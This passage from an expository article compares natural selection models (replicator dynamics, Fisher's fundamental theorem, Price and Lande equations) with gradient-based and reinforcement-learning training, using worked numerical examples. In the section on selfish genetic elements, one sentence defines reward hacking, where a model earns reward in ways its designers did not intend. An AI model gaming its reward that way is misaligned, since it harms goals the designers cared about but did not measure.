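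The difference matters most when a formerly bad action becomes good. In one test, based on matching pennies, the player won by choosing the same side of a coin as the opponent, who played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails after that. The player also had a useless third option that forfeited the round. By the time of the switch, the softmax method had made tails so improbable that its logit could recover only slowly. The method's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while that of the multiplicative weights algorithm stayed constant. In three card games whose rewards the researchers reversed during training, networks using the new rule approached equilibrium play faster, and came closer to it, than networks using the ordinary policy gradient.

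The repair makes updates noisier when the algorithm sees only the reward of the action it took. An action with a probability of 1 percent is taken about once in a hundred tries, so an unbiased estimate of its value has to multiply each of its rewards by 100. In the ordinary policy gradient, the same factor of 0.01 that makes softmax learning slow to revive rare actions also cancels this weight, which reduces noise. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that neural replicator dynamics loses this cancellation and its updates vary more as a result.

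### Conjugate natural selection

The exact results so far require one adjustable number for each type, which is infeasible if the types are all possible genomes or all possible answers to a question. A practical model describes the whole distribution with a limited number of parameters $\theta$, so each frequency is a function $x_i(\theta)$. The replicator equation may then lead to a distribution that no value of $\theta$ can produce.

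Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, prove that the natural gradient is the best compromise. The replicator equation asks each $\ln x_i$ to change at the rate $f_i-\bar f$. Their measure of error is the average squared deviation from this target, weighted by frequency:

$$E = \frac12\sum_i x_i\left[\frac{d\ln x_i}{dt} - (f_i-\bar f)\right]^2.$$

The rate of change of $\ln x_i$ is a sum of terms, one for each parameter, in which the speed of the parameter multiplies the slope of $\ln x_i$ with respect to it. Minimizing $E$ is therefore an ordinary linear regression, with the speeds of the parameters as the coefficients. Its solution is

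$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = I(\theta)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \bar f,$$

where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information matrix. This is natural gradient ascent on mean fitness.

For example, suppose a trait follows a bell curve of fixed width and $\theta$ is its mean. Under the formula, the mean changes at a rate equal to the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the selection term of the Price equation. The rest of the distribution may fit badly. If fitness has two equal peaks, one on either side of the mean, selection will split the population into two clusters, but the model will remain a single bell curve with the same mean. The theorem guarantees the best fit at each moment within the chosen family of distributions, and Raab and colleagues warn that this fit is useful only if the family suits the problem. Errors can also accumulate, because each step starts from the fitted distribution rather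 than the one selection would have produced.

In the paper's demonstration, $\theta$ consists of five numbers describing a cloud of candidate solutions to a problem with many local minima. At each step the program draws 40 candidates from the cloud and uses their scores to move it. This differs from ordinary network training, where $\theta$ is itself the single candidate. A language model is an intermediate case, since its weights define a probability distribution over answers. Of the available methods, natural gradient ascent on the model's expected reward would best imitate selection among answers. Standard training does not use it, partly because inverting the Fisher matrix takes so much computation for a large model.

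### Types that are absent

As with the selection step, a type with frequency zero stays at zero. Biologists therefore often add mutation. If $Q_{ji}$ is the probability that an offspring of type $j$ has type $i$, the replicator-mutator equation is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j x_jf_jQ_{ji} - x_i\bar f.$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) pairs this equation with softmax learning that has an entropy bonus, which rewards keeping the probabilities spread out. Mutation and the entropy bonus both keep rare options from disappearing, but nothing in the bonus corresponds to the pattern of which types mutate into which.

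Reinforcement learning can run into a similar limit. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a simple policy with GRPO on 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. A trait spread when it correlated with reward, even though the reward did not depend on it, but a trait absent from every action could not. Rad and colleagues conclude more broadly that such training cannot reliably extend a language model's abilities. This follows in their model, which treats ways of reasoning as separate options with no shared parameters. In a real network, however, every answer has some probability above zero, and training on one problem can make the model more likely to give answers it has never produced to another problem. The practical barrier is that the model may never sample an extremely improbable answer, in which case the grader cannot reward it.

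### When there is nothing to climb

Under frequency-dependent selection, the replicator equation is not always a gradient flow. Harper's *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) shows that it is one if each type's fitness is the partial derivative of some function $V(x)$ with respect to that type's frequency. This holds if adding individuals of type $j$ affects the fitness of type $i$ exactly as adding individuals of type $i$ affects the fitness of type $j$. When these effects are also proportional to frequency, $V$ is half the mean fitness, so selection still follows the gradient of mean fitness uphill.

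Rock-paper-scissors violates the condition. Male side-blotched lizards come in three colours, and in Baez's summary orange beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange. If each type's fitness is the frequency of the type it beats minus that of the type that beats it, mean fitness is zero at every point. Its gradient is therefore zero, yet the frequencies keep changing. The three fitnesses also add up to zero, so the product $x_1x_2x_3$ stays constant. Unless the population starts at equal shares or lacks a type, it circles the point of equal shares and repeatedly returns to where it began. No function can increase all the way around a closed loop, so this motion is not gradient ascent under any metric. With separate generations, the product shrinks at each step and the population spirals outwards.

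This has no counterpart in a network with a fixed loss, but it does in networks that train against each other, because each network changes the problem the others face. Hennes and colleagues found that, in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, the average over the cycles converged to the equilibrium mixture of strategies under the replicator equation but not under the softmax policy gradient.

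## Fisher's fundamental theorem and the cases where mean fitness falls

In 1930 the geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which equates the rate of increase in a species' fitness with its genetic variance in fitness. He compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Mean fitness can nevertheless fall in several ways while selection is at work. Taken at face value, the theorem would rule this out, and selection would never make a population less fit, just as small enough steps of gradient descent never raise a fixed loss. Fisher knew that mean fitness could fall, and as Birch (2015) points out in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, he constructed an example himself.

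### Fixed fitnesses and exact copies

Suppose that every type has a fixed growth rate $f_i$ and that offspring are exact copies of their parents. Mean fitness, $\bar f = \sum_i x_if_i$, can then change only because the frequencies $x_i$ change. Baez puts the replicator equation into its rate of change and obtains

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \sum_i f_i\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_i f_i\,x_i\,(f_i-\bar f) = \sum_i x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

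The third step works because the deviations from the mean, weighted by frequency, sum to zero. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the types present are equally fit. With separate generations, mean fitness rises by $\mathrm{Var}(w)/\bar w$ per generation. For the bacteria that leave 1.2 and 1.0 descendants, with the fitter type at 10 percent, the variance is 0.0036 and the mean is 1.02, so mean fitness rises by 0.0035.

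Gradient descent in very small steps obeys the same law, because the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, and the variance in fitness is the squared length of the gradient of mean fitness in Shahshahani's metric. The correspondence fails for large steps. Mean fitness is a weighted average, so it is linear in the frequencies and selection cannot overshoot. Mean fitness rises by $\mathrm{Var}(w)/\bar w$ even if one type leaves a thousand times as many descendants as another. Loss surfaces are usually curved, so a large step can raise the loss. On $10x^2+y^2$, for example, one step from (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.11 raises the loss from 11 to about 15.

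### Price's reading

Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a population climbing a landscape whose height is mean fitness, and he read Fisher's theorem as support for this picture. Fisher objected, but he explained the theorem so obscurely that for decades most geneticists thought it held only under special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that the theorem holds very generally if it is taken to describe only part of the change in mean fitness.

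To find this part, predict each individual's fitness by adding up a contribution $b$ for every copy of every allele it carries, and choose the contributions that fit the population best. These are the alleles' average effects. If $p$ is the average number of copies of an allele per individual, mean fitness is $\sum bp$, with any constant folded into the contributions. Primes mark the next generation:

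$$\Delta\bar w = \sum b\,(p'-p) + \sum p'\,(b'-b).$$

The first sum is the change due to gene frequencies, with average effects held fixed. Fisher attributed it to natural selection and the second sum to the environment, which for him included climate, crowding and other species. It also included epistasis and dominance (two copies of the same gene having a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects), because both make an allele's average effect depend on which other alleles are common.

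The first sum is also a variance. If fitness is scaled so that its mean is 1, selection changes the average number of copies of an allele by the covariance between copies and fitness. Multiplying each covariance by its $b$ and adding the products gives $\mathrm{Cov}(g,w)$, where $g$ is the fitness predicted from an individual's genes. The errors of a best-fitting prediction do not covary with the prediction, so $\mathrm{Cov}(g,w) = \mathrm{Var}(g)$, which is the additive genetic variance in fitness.

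Ewens and Lessard (2015) devised an example in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, and Grafen (2018) extended it in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. Individuals with two copies of an allele have a fitness of 1.2 and make up 20 percent of the population, those with one copy have a fitness of 1.0 and make up 40 percent, and those with none have a fitness of 0.9 and make up the other 40 percent. Each copy has an average effect of 0.143 on fitness. Selection raises the average number of copies from 0.80 to 0.88, so the partial change in mean fitness is 0.143 × 0.08, or 0.0114. The total change also depends on how the survivors mate.

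| Mating system | Partial change | Remainder | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mating | +0.0114 | −0.0041 | +0.0074 |
| Self-fertilization | +0.0114 | +0.0106 | +0.0220 |

When one-copy individuals self-fertilize, a quarter of their offspring have two copies, a quarter have none, and half have one. The offspring with two copies or none have an average fitness of 1.05, compared with 1.0 for those with one copy, so self-fertilization raises mean fitness further. Random mating has the opposite effect because it produces more one-copy individuals than there were at the start.

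Price concluded that selection always acts to improve fitness under the conditions of a moment earlier. Since those conditions keep changing, he thought mean fitness was "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". He did not derive those odds from the theorem, but they fit Fisher's simpler point that a species' average growth rate has to stay near zero in the long run, or the species would die out or overrun the earth. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) likewise describes the total change in mean fitness as usually close to zero, with the environmental part often negative. If crowding keeps a population at a constant size, mean fitness is 1 in every generation, however much its members' eyesight or speed improves. Similarly, GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so the average advantage is always zero even while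 the model improves.

### A prisoner's dilemma in full

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. Suppose that individuals inherit their strategy, meet at random and grow in number at a rate equal to their average payoff. If 90 percent cooperate, then

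- a cooperator's fitness is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7;
- a defector's fitness is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6;
- mean fitness is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89.

Fisher's partial change equals the variance in fitness, 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.9², or about +0.325 per unit of time. It is positive because the fitter type is spreading.

The spread of defection also makes everyone worse off. Under the replicator equation, the cooperators' share falls at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.171. Each type's payoff depends on that share, so a cooperator's fitness falls at a rate of 3 × 0.171 = 0.513 and a defector's at (5 − 1) × 0.171 = 0.684. The frequency-weighted average of these losses is 0.530. The total change in mean fitness is therefore 0.325 − 0.530, or about −0.205.

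Mean fitness keeps falling until everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1. In total, Fisher's partial changes add up to a gain of 1.305, while mean fitness drops by 1.89. The example has no dominance, no epistasis and no change in physical conditions. The environment consists entirely of the other players, and selection changed it by increasing the proportion who defect.

Self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, can go wrong in exactly this way. Let a policy cooperate with probability $p$ against a copy that cooperates with probability $q$. Its expected payoff is

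$$F(p,q) = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q).$$

At $p = q = 0.9$, the slope of the payoff with respect to $p$ alone is −1.9, so a learner that treats its opponent as fixed will defect more. If both copies change together, the slope is +1.2, so both would gain by cooperating more. Ordinary self-play follows the first slope, and the average payoff falls from 2.89 to 1. Smaller steps would prevent the overshoot in the narrow valley, but they would only slow this decline.

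### Does the partial change matter?

Fisher attributed his partial change both to changes in gene frequency and to natural selection itself. Ewens and Lessard reject both descriptions and also doubt that the theorem has much long-term relevance. Birch sides with the sceptics and explains that the central difficulty is that selection changes average effects by changing gene frequencies, so the second sum also contains consequences of selection. Birch considers it empty to reply that the partial change is due to selection "in a constant genic environment", because where genes interact or fitness depends on frequency, selection cannot act without altering that environment.

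Grafen defends Fisher by considering a case without selection. If the figures 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 in the earlier example were heights in metres and everyone had the same fitness, random mating would still lower the average height by 0.004 in the first generation, and self-fertilization would raise it by 0.010. A measure of selection should be zero in both cases, as the additive part is, but the total change is not. This seems a good reason to leave the effects of mating out of any measure of selection.

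Grafen's argument for leaving out the changes in each genotype's fitness is weaker. He points out that these changes come after selection has acted, and that Darwin's mechanism has no foresight. Lack of foresight explains why selection doesn't avoid the loss in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't show that something other than selection caused the loss. Ewens and Lessard (2019) answered him in *The left-hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, and Grafen acknowledged a year later that they remained unconvinced.

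Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, offers a more practical defence. In his example, selfish individuals do better than their neighbours, so selfishness spreads and average fitness falls. Someone who assumes that individuals act as if to maximize their own fitness will predict this spread correctly, while someone who assumes that populations maximize their average fitness will predict the opposite. Gardner is right, as the prisoner's dilemma shows, but he is defending a claim about individuals. Lessard, writing alone, avoids the question of causes by reading the partial change as the part of the change that stays the same however mating reshuffles the genes. The figure of 0.0114 in both rows of the table illustrates this.

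Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces Fisher's two sums to the product rule, which splits the change in any product into a part for each factor. Economists use the same split on wage gaps. One part shows how much of a gap comes from differences in, say, education, at the first group's rate of pay for education, and the other shows how much comes from differences in the rate of pay. Economists often care most about the second part, since it may reveal discrimination, while Fisher cared about the first. The algebra holds whatever the causes are, but a causal reading requires deciding what to hold fixed, and Frank thinks people will go on disagreeing about that.

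Frank also compares Fisher's method with gradient descent, which changes each parameter according to a slope calculated with the other parameters held fixed. The comparison is fair, but the neglected part behaves differently in the two cases. With a smooth, fixed loss, the gain from a step shrinks in proportion to the step, while the error from ignoring interactions shrinks with its square, so small steps make the error negligible. The neglected part is also small in the random-mating example, where the partial change makes up about 99 percent of the total from the second generation on. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, it is larger than the gain at any step size. Fisher's first sum predicts progress reliably only when the second sum is small, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be.

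### Recombination

Even when every genotype has a fixed fitness, sexual reproduction can lower mean fitness. For example, a sexually reproducing species with one copy of each gene might have alleles A and a at one gene and B and b at another. The matched pairs, AB and ab, have a fitness of 1, and the mismatched pairs, Ab and aB, have a fitness of 0.5. If half the population is AB and half is ab, every individual has a fitness of 1, so there are no fitness differences for selection to act on. After random mating with free recombination, a quarter of the offspring are mismatched, and mean fitness falls to 0.875. In the next generation, selection against the mismatched pairs would raise it to 0.929, but another round of mating brings it down to 0.839.

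In this example, the population can recover if one matched pair becomes more common than the other and takes over. Birch describes a two-gene model that Moran published in 1964, in which mean fitness declines and the population settles far from any peak. In both models, an allele spreads because its present carriers do well, but their offspring may inherit it with a less well-matched allele of the other gene.

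Recombination has no direct counterpart in a training run, which has no second parent. The closest analogue is that gradient descent changes many parameters at once, each as if the others were fixed. Suppose the loss is $(a+b-1)^2$ and both parameters start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.6, each moves to 1.2. Either change alone would reduce the loss from 1 to 0.04, but together they raise it to 1.96. Lowering the learning rate to 0.1 fixes this, and the loss falls to 0.36. Weaker selection, however, doesn't fix the problem in the two-gene example. If a mismatch reduces fitness only a tenth as much, the first round of mating lowers mean fitness a tenth as much, but selection in the next generation raises it only about a hundredth as much.

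### Selfish genetic elements

In species with two copies of each gene, each copy normally has an even chance of entering a given egg or sperm. Some alleles, called drivers, enter more than half of the eggs or sperm, so they can spread even if they harm the organisms that carry them.

Suppose a driver enters 90 percent of the eggs and sperm of individuals with one copy. One copy does no harm, but two copies halve fitness. While the driver is rare, nearly all its carriers have one copy, so its frequency grows by a factor of 1.8 per generation. Its growth slows as two-copy individuals become common, but with these numbers it still replaces the normal allele, and mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.5.

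Price lists the absence of this kind of selection among the few assumptions that Fisher's theorem needs, so the theorem fails when a driver is present. It still holds in the prisoner's dilemma, which only makes the second sum large. In the Price equation, the driver's advantage appears in the term for transmission from parent to offspring, not in the covariance between an organism's genes and its number of offspring.

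Standard gradient training has no equivalent of a driver, a gene that spreads while lowering mean fitness. Parameters don't leave copies, and backpropagation calculates every parameter's slope from the same loss, so no parameter can gain at the expense of the loss. Reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its designers did not want, is a different failure because the measured reward goes up. The harm is to something the designers cared about but did not measure.

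### Mutation load

Mutation lowers mean fitness because a well-adapted organism has more ways to get worse than to get better. Suppose the best type has a fitness of 1 and a fraction $u$ of its offspring carry a mutation that reduces fitness by $s$. If harmful mutations never reverse, the best type's frequency changes from $q$ to $q(1-u)/\bar w$ in each generation, where $\bar w$ is mean fitness. The frequency can settle only when $\bar w = 1-u$. If 1 percent of offspring are mutants, a population that starts with only the best type declines from a mean fitness of 1 to 0.99. This final value does not depend on $s$, as long as $s$ is larger than $u$, because more harmful mutants stay rarer. Mutants with a 10 percent disadvantage build up to 10 percent of the population, and those with a 50 percent disadvantage to only 2 percent.

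*Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits* accordingly lists mutation among the conditions under which the simple version of Fisher's theorem fails. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) presents a model with mutation in which fitness depends on one trait with a best value. If the population is centred on that value, a slightly higher average trait value is no better than a slightly lower one, so the additive genetic variance in fitness is zero. Selection still raises mean fitness by removing extreme individuals on both sides, while mutation spreads the population out again. Grafen concludes that Fisher's theorem covers only selection that pushes a trait in one direction. This is a notable concession from the theorem's strongest defender, because it means the partial change omits an immediate effect of selection on fitness.

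If the best value keeps moving in the model, the population trails behind it, and the gap is smaller when mutation supplies more variation, so less mutation is not always better. By contrast, *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* describes the reduction principle, under which selection favours the lowest possible rates of mutation and recombination in a large, randomly mating population at equilibrium in a constant environment.

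SGD with a constant learning rate has a close counterpart to mutation load. The earlier model has one parameter and two training examples, whose losses are $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta-3)^2$. The average loss has its minimum, 1, at $\theta = 2$. If training starts there and uses one random example per step, each step pulls the parameter towards 1 or towards 3, so it keeps moving around 2. The average loss rises and settles at about 1.11 with a learning rate of 0.1, or about 1.01 with a learning rate of 0.01. The lower rate gives a lower loss but would follow a moving minimum more slowly, the same trade-off that mutation creates in Grafen's model.

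### Coevolving enemies

Fisher expected most of the deterioration of a species' environment to come from other organisms, which selection is also making fitter. In *Host–parasite coevolution*, Lively and Wade (2022) calculate this effect for parasites that can evade a host's immune system only if their genotype matches the host's. A mismatch reduces a parasite's fitness by $s$, and a match reduces the host's fitness by $v$.

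Suppose there are two genotypes, both costs are 0.5, and 70 percent of hosts and half of parasites have the first genotype. Parasites of the first genotype have a fitness of 0.85, and the others 0.65. Selection raises the first genotype to 56.7 percent of parasites, which increases the parasites' mean fitness by 0.013. All hosts start with the same fitness because both kinds of parasite are equally common, so selection does not change the host genotype frequencies. The hosts' mean fitness still falls from 0.750 to 0.737, by as much as the parasites' mean fitness rose.

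Once hosts respond as well, the advantage alternates between the two species. Lively and Wade ran their model for 200 generations with four genotypes on each side. Each species' mean fitness fell periodically, when its losses from the other's adaptation exceeded its own gains from selection. When they changed the model so that a match helped the host, the environmental term became positive for both species, so other species' evolution is not always a form of deterioration.

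Adversarial training has the same structure. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network learns to produce fake images and another learns to detect them. A toy version has two numbers, with $x$ trained to lower the product $xy$ and $y$ trained to raise it. With a learning rate $\eta$, a simultaneous step is

$$x' = x-\eta y, \qquad y' = y+\eta x.$$

Each change would help its own side if the other side stayed fixed. Together, the changes move the pair around the balance point at (0, 0) and multiply its distance from that point by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, the distance grows by 64 percent in 100 steps. In the limit of very small steps, the pair circles forever, as the rock-paper-scissors population does.

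When a network is trained against an opponent, its loss can rise even if it has not become worse at its task, because the opponent may have improved. Price was disappointed that Fisher's theorem offered no fixed standard of fitness. Engineers can supply one for networks by testing each new network against saved copies of earlier opponents. Biologists can occasionally do the equivalent by testing hosts against frozen parasites from earlier generations.

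### What "gradient ascent on fitness" can mean

Birch separates claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about individuals' fitness, and claims about where evolution stops from claims about its direction. Mean fitness rises under selection among fixed types that copy themselves exactly. In Birch's account, it also rises reliably in single-gene models with random mating, if genotypes differ only in survival and their fitness does not depend on frequency. If any of these assumptions is relaxed, mean fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise.

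Selection can stop far from the point where mean fitness is highest. Grafen uses the hawk-dove game, in which hawks fight over a resource and doves share it. With the payoffs he chose, a population made up only of doves would have 6.25 offspring each, before any allowance for crowding. Selection instead stops at equal numbers of hawks and doves, because both then have the same number of offspring, 5.625 each.

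Selection can also be gradient ascent on something other than mean fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, let $y$ be the share of defectors and define $V = 2y-y^2/2$. The replicator equation is exactly gradient ascent on $V$ in Shahshahani's metric, and $V$ rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. $V$ is highest when everyone defects, where mean fitness is lowest. A function like $V$ always exists when there are two types, but with three there may be none, as in rock-paper-scissors.

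The most general correct version of the claim that selection increases fitness is about individuals. Let $F(p,q)$ now be the fitness of an individual with trait value $p$ in a population where nearly everyone has the value $q$. If inheritance is faithful and no allele biases its own transmission, selection moves the population in the direction in which $F$ rises with $p$ when $q$ is held fixed. This movement then changes $q$, which changes the slope. If $F$ doesn't depend on $q$, this is ordinary ascent on a fixed objective, like training on a fixed loss. If $F$ does depend on $q$, the process is more like self-play, where each step improves a player against the current opponents but may leave all the players worse off.

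Anyone who wants to conclude that evolution optimized a particular trait therefore has to show which case applies. Birch recommends giving up the search for a universal maximization principle and instead checking, for each trait, whether the conditions for maximization held while it evolved.

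## The Lande equation and the genetic covariance matrix

Traits such as height and wing length vary continuously and depend on many genes, most of which biologists cannot identify. In the 1970s the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande found an equation for the evolution of such traits that needs only their averages, variances and covariances:

$$\Delta\bar z = G\,\nabla\ln\bar W.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the vector of trait means and $\bar W$ is mean fitness. The matrix $G$ has the traits' additive genetic variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The equation has the form of a gradient step with $G$ as the preconditioner.

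### From the breeder's equation to a gradient

Animal and plant breeders had long used a simpler formula. If the selected parents exceed the average of their generation by $S$, the offspring exceed it by

$$\Delta\bar z = h^2S, \qquad h^2 = \frac{V_A}{V_P},$$

where $V_A$ is the additive genetic variance, $V_P$ is the total variance of the trait, and their ratio $h^2$ is the heritability. If the parents are 10 centimetres taller than average and heritability is 0.3, the offspring will be 3 centimetres taller than average.

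This formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that only selection shifts the trait between parents and offspring, so a change in the weather or biased mutation would make the prediction wrong. The second, which Queller (2017) calls the separation condition in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, is that an individual's genes have no further relation to its fitness once the trait is accounted for. Patches of rich soil can violate this condition by making some plants both taller and more fertile. Tall plants then leave more offspring, but if height itself does nothing for fertility, the next generation will be no taller.

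Under natural selection, $S$ is the covariance of relative fitness and the trait, as in the Price equation. Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, turned this covariance into a gradient by assuming that the trait follows a normal distribution $p(z)$, whose variance stays the same when its mean moves. He also assumed an infinite population, which rules out chance, and a fitness $W(z)$ that depends only on an individual's own trait value. Mean fitness is then $\bar W = \int p(z)W(z)\,dz$. Moving the mean changes only $p$, and the slope of a normal curve with respect to its mean is $p(z)(z-\bar z)/V_P$. Therefore

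$$\frac{d\bar W}{d\bar z} = \frac{1}{V_P}\int (z-\bar z)\,p(z)\,W(z)\,dz = \frac{\bar W S}{V_P}.$$

It follows that $S = V_P\,d\ln\bar W/d\bar z$. Putting this into the breeder's equation cancels $V_P$ and leaves

$$\Delta\bar z = V_A\,\frac{d\ln\bar W}{d\bar z}.$$

With several traits, matrices $P$ and $G$ replace $V_P$ and $V_A$, and a vector $s$ replaces $S$. The selection gradient is $\beta = P^{-1}s = \nabla\ln\bar W$, and the response is $G\beta$. Lande published this version in 1979. It also assumes that the genetic contributions to the traits are jointly normal. In a later account of his work (*Theoretical Population Biology*, 2011), Lande defends normality with the central limit theorem, by which sums of many small, nearly independent effects tend towards a normal distribution.

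### The slope of a blurred surface

The regression slope in the Price equation approaches the gradient of individual fitness only as the population narrows. Lande's equation holds for a normally distributed population of any width, but it uses the gradient of a different surface, on which each point is the average of $W$ over the whole population. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, describes the selection gradient as the average slope of relative fitness across the population.

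For example, suppose that only animals more than one standard deviation larger than average survive. The slope of $W$ at the mean is zero, so an algorithm that followed the gradient there would not move. But mean fitness is 0.16 and rises with the mean at a rate of 0.24 per standard deviation, so the selection gradient is about 1.53 per standard deviation. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation's average would be 0.61 standard deviations higher.

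Blurring can also remove peaks. Suppose $W$ has two equal bell-shaped peaks at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. An individual at 0 has about a quarter of the fitness of one on a peak, but a normal population with a standard deviation of 1 has its highest mean fitness when its mean trait value is 0. Evolution strategies smooth an objective in the same way. In a biological population, all trait variation contributes to the blur, including variation due to food or weather, but only heritable variation moves the mean.

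Averaging fitness over the phenotype distribution also limits how sharply $\ln\bar W$ can curve downwards. With one trait, its second derivative is never below $-1/V_P$. A step of $V_A\beta$ would raise $\ln\bar W$ by $V_A\beta^2$ if the slope stayed constant. Since $V_A$ is no larger than $V_P$, curvature can cancel at most half of that gain. Mean fitness therefore rises however strong selection is, as long as Lande's assumptions hold. Gradient descent has no such built-in limit on curvature, so a step that is too large can increase the loss.

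### When a trait moves against selection

Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and a genetic covariance of 0.8, and the selection gradient is (0.2, −0.1). Selection favours raising the first trait and lowering the second. The response is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ -0.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.12\\ 0.06\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second trait rises as well, because many of the genes that raise the first trait also raise the second. Selection acts three times as strongly on the difference between the traits as on their sum, but the population has nine times as much variance in the sum. The sum therefore changes three times as much as the difference.

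Mean fitness still increases, by about 0.2 × 0.12 − 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent. Without covariance, the response would have been (0.2, −0.1) and the gain about 5 percent. Here $G$ turns the step 53 degrees away from the gradient, although Grimmer calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". Lande describes the population as going uphill, but not by the steepest route.

Male and female body weight are a common example of genetically correlated traits, since most of the genes that affect one also affect the other. In Lande's models, sexual selection for heavier males makes both sexes heavier almost in parallel, while the difference between them evolves much more slowly.

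### Measuring the selection gradient

In 1983 Lande and Stevan Arnold showed that biologists can estimate $\beta$ without knowing the fitness surface. Biologists measure several traits on each individual, count its surviving offspring, and use multiple regression to fit relative fitness to all the traits at once. The regression coefficients are the selection gradient. Svensson (2023) writes in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* that this method set off a "cottage industry" of field studies.

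The regression matters because comparing survivors with the original population can mislead. Suppose the two traits above each have a total variance of 2 and their total covariance is 1. The selection differentials are then $P\beta = (0.3, 0)$, so survivors have the same average for the second trait as the original population. The single-trait breeder's equation would therefore predict no change in that trait, but selection acts directly against it, and its average will be higher in the next generation.

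Multiple regression separates only the traits it includes, so an important unmeasured trait can still distort the result. The estimate also describes selection only under the conditions of the study. In a population of red deer, females that gave birth earlier in the year had more offspring over their lives. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* combines this advantage with a heritability of 0.17 and predicts that births should have moved about 1.5 days earlier over 45 years. The prediction is 2.0 days when based only on females that died naturally, and close to zero when based only on females shot in culls.

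### G and the matrices that optimizers use

In Frank's law, $G$ occupies the same position as the optimizers' preconditioners, but these matrices come from different places.

| Matrix | Source of information | Cost with $n$ traits or parameters | Relation to the objective's curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Heritable differences among living individuals | No calculation, but a whole population | Matches it only under special conditions |
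| Newton's inverse Hessian | Second derivatives at the current point | Storage grows as $n^2$, inversion as $n^3$ | Exact at that point |
| Natural gradient's inverse Fisher matrix | How each parameter changes the probabilities of the model's outputs | As for Newton, plus averaging over outputs | Close for some losses when the model fits the data well |
| Adam's diagonal matrix | Recent sizes of each parameter's gradient | One extra number per parameter | Rough, and it omits interactions between parameters |

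Frank classifies such methods by the points they use. Newton's method uses a single point, a population uses many points at once, and Adam uses the recent history of one point in place of a population. Adam's matrix is diagonal, so (momentum aside) it changes the size of each parameter's step but never its sign, and it could not produce the reversal in the two-trait example.

If the curvature matrix of the objective were the inverse of the $G$ above, Newton's method would take the same step as the population, (0.12, 0.06), and on a quadratic surface this step would land on the peak. The population's step depends only on $G$ and the gradient, so it would be the same on any surface with that gradient, wherever the peak is.

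For a model with a billion parameters, a full matrix would have about $5\times10^{17}$ distinct entries, so engineers use approximations. A population never has to calculate $G$, but its $N$ individuals can vary in at most $N-1$ independent directions. In *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, Vanchurin (2026) puts the effective number of directions of genetic variation at around 100 for genomes about a billion letters long.

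### When variation matches curvature

Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, work out conditions under which selection does become Newton's method. The traits must start out normal and be passed on exactly. The growth rate $f$ must be a quadratic function of the traits, with curvature $C$ (the negative of its matrix of second derivatives). No mutation or recombination may add new variation. If $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance matrix at the start and $\mu_0$ the mean, then after selection for a time $t$,

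$$\Sigma_t^{-1} = \Sigma_0^{-1} + tC, \qquad \mu_t-\mu_0 = \left(\tfrac{1}{t}\,\Sigma_0^{-1}+C\right)^{-1}\nabla f.$$

As $t$ grows, the starting variation matters less and the total change approaches $C^{-1}\nabla f$, which is Newton's step.

The narrow valley turned upside down is $f = -(10x^2+y^2)$, with curvatures of 20 and 2. Suppose a population's mean starts at (1, 1), with a variance of 1 in each direction. By $t = 10$ the mean has reached about (0.005, 0.048), and the variances are also about 0.005 and 0.048. Their ratio is close to 1 to 10, the inverse of the ratio of the curvatures. But the variances approach this ratio only as they shrink toward zero, and by this time the population has lost 99.5 percent of its variance in $x$ and 95 percent in $y$.

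In a finite population, the normal approximation also fails once a few types dominate, so Otwinowski and LaMont find that selection of intermediate strength gives the most information about the surface. Mutation can restore variation, but they see no reason to expect new mutations to align with the curvature.

Selection can also be described as following the natural gradient, since the Fisher information for the mean of a normal distribution is the inverse of its covariance matrix. The distribution here describes variation within a population, whereas engineers who apply the natural gradient to a network usually mean the distribution of the network's outputs.

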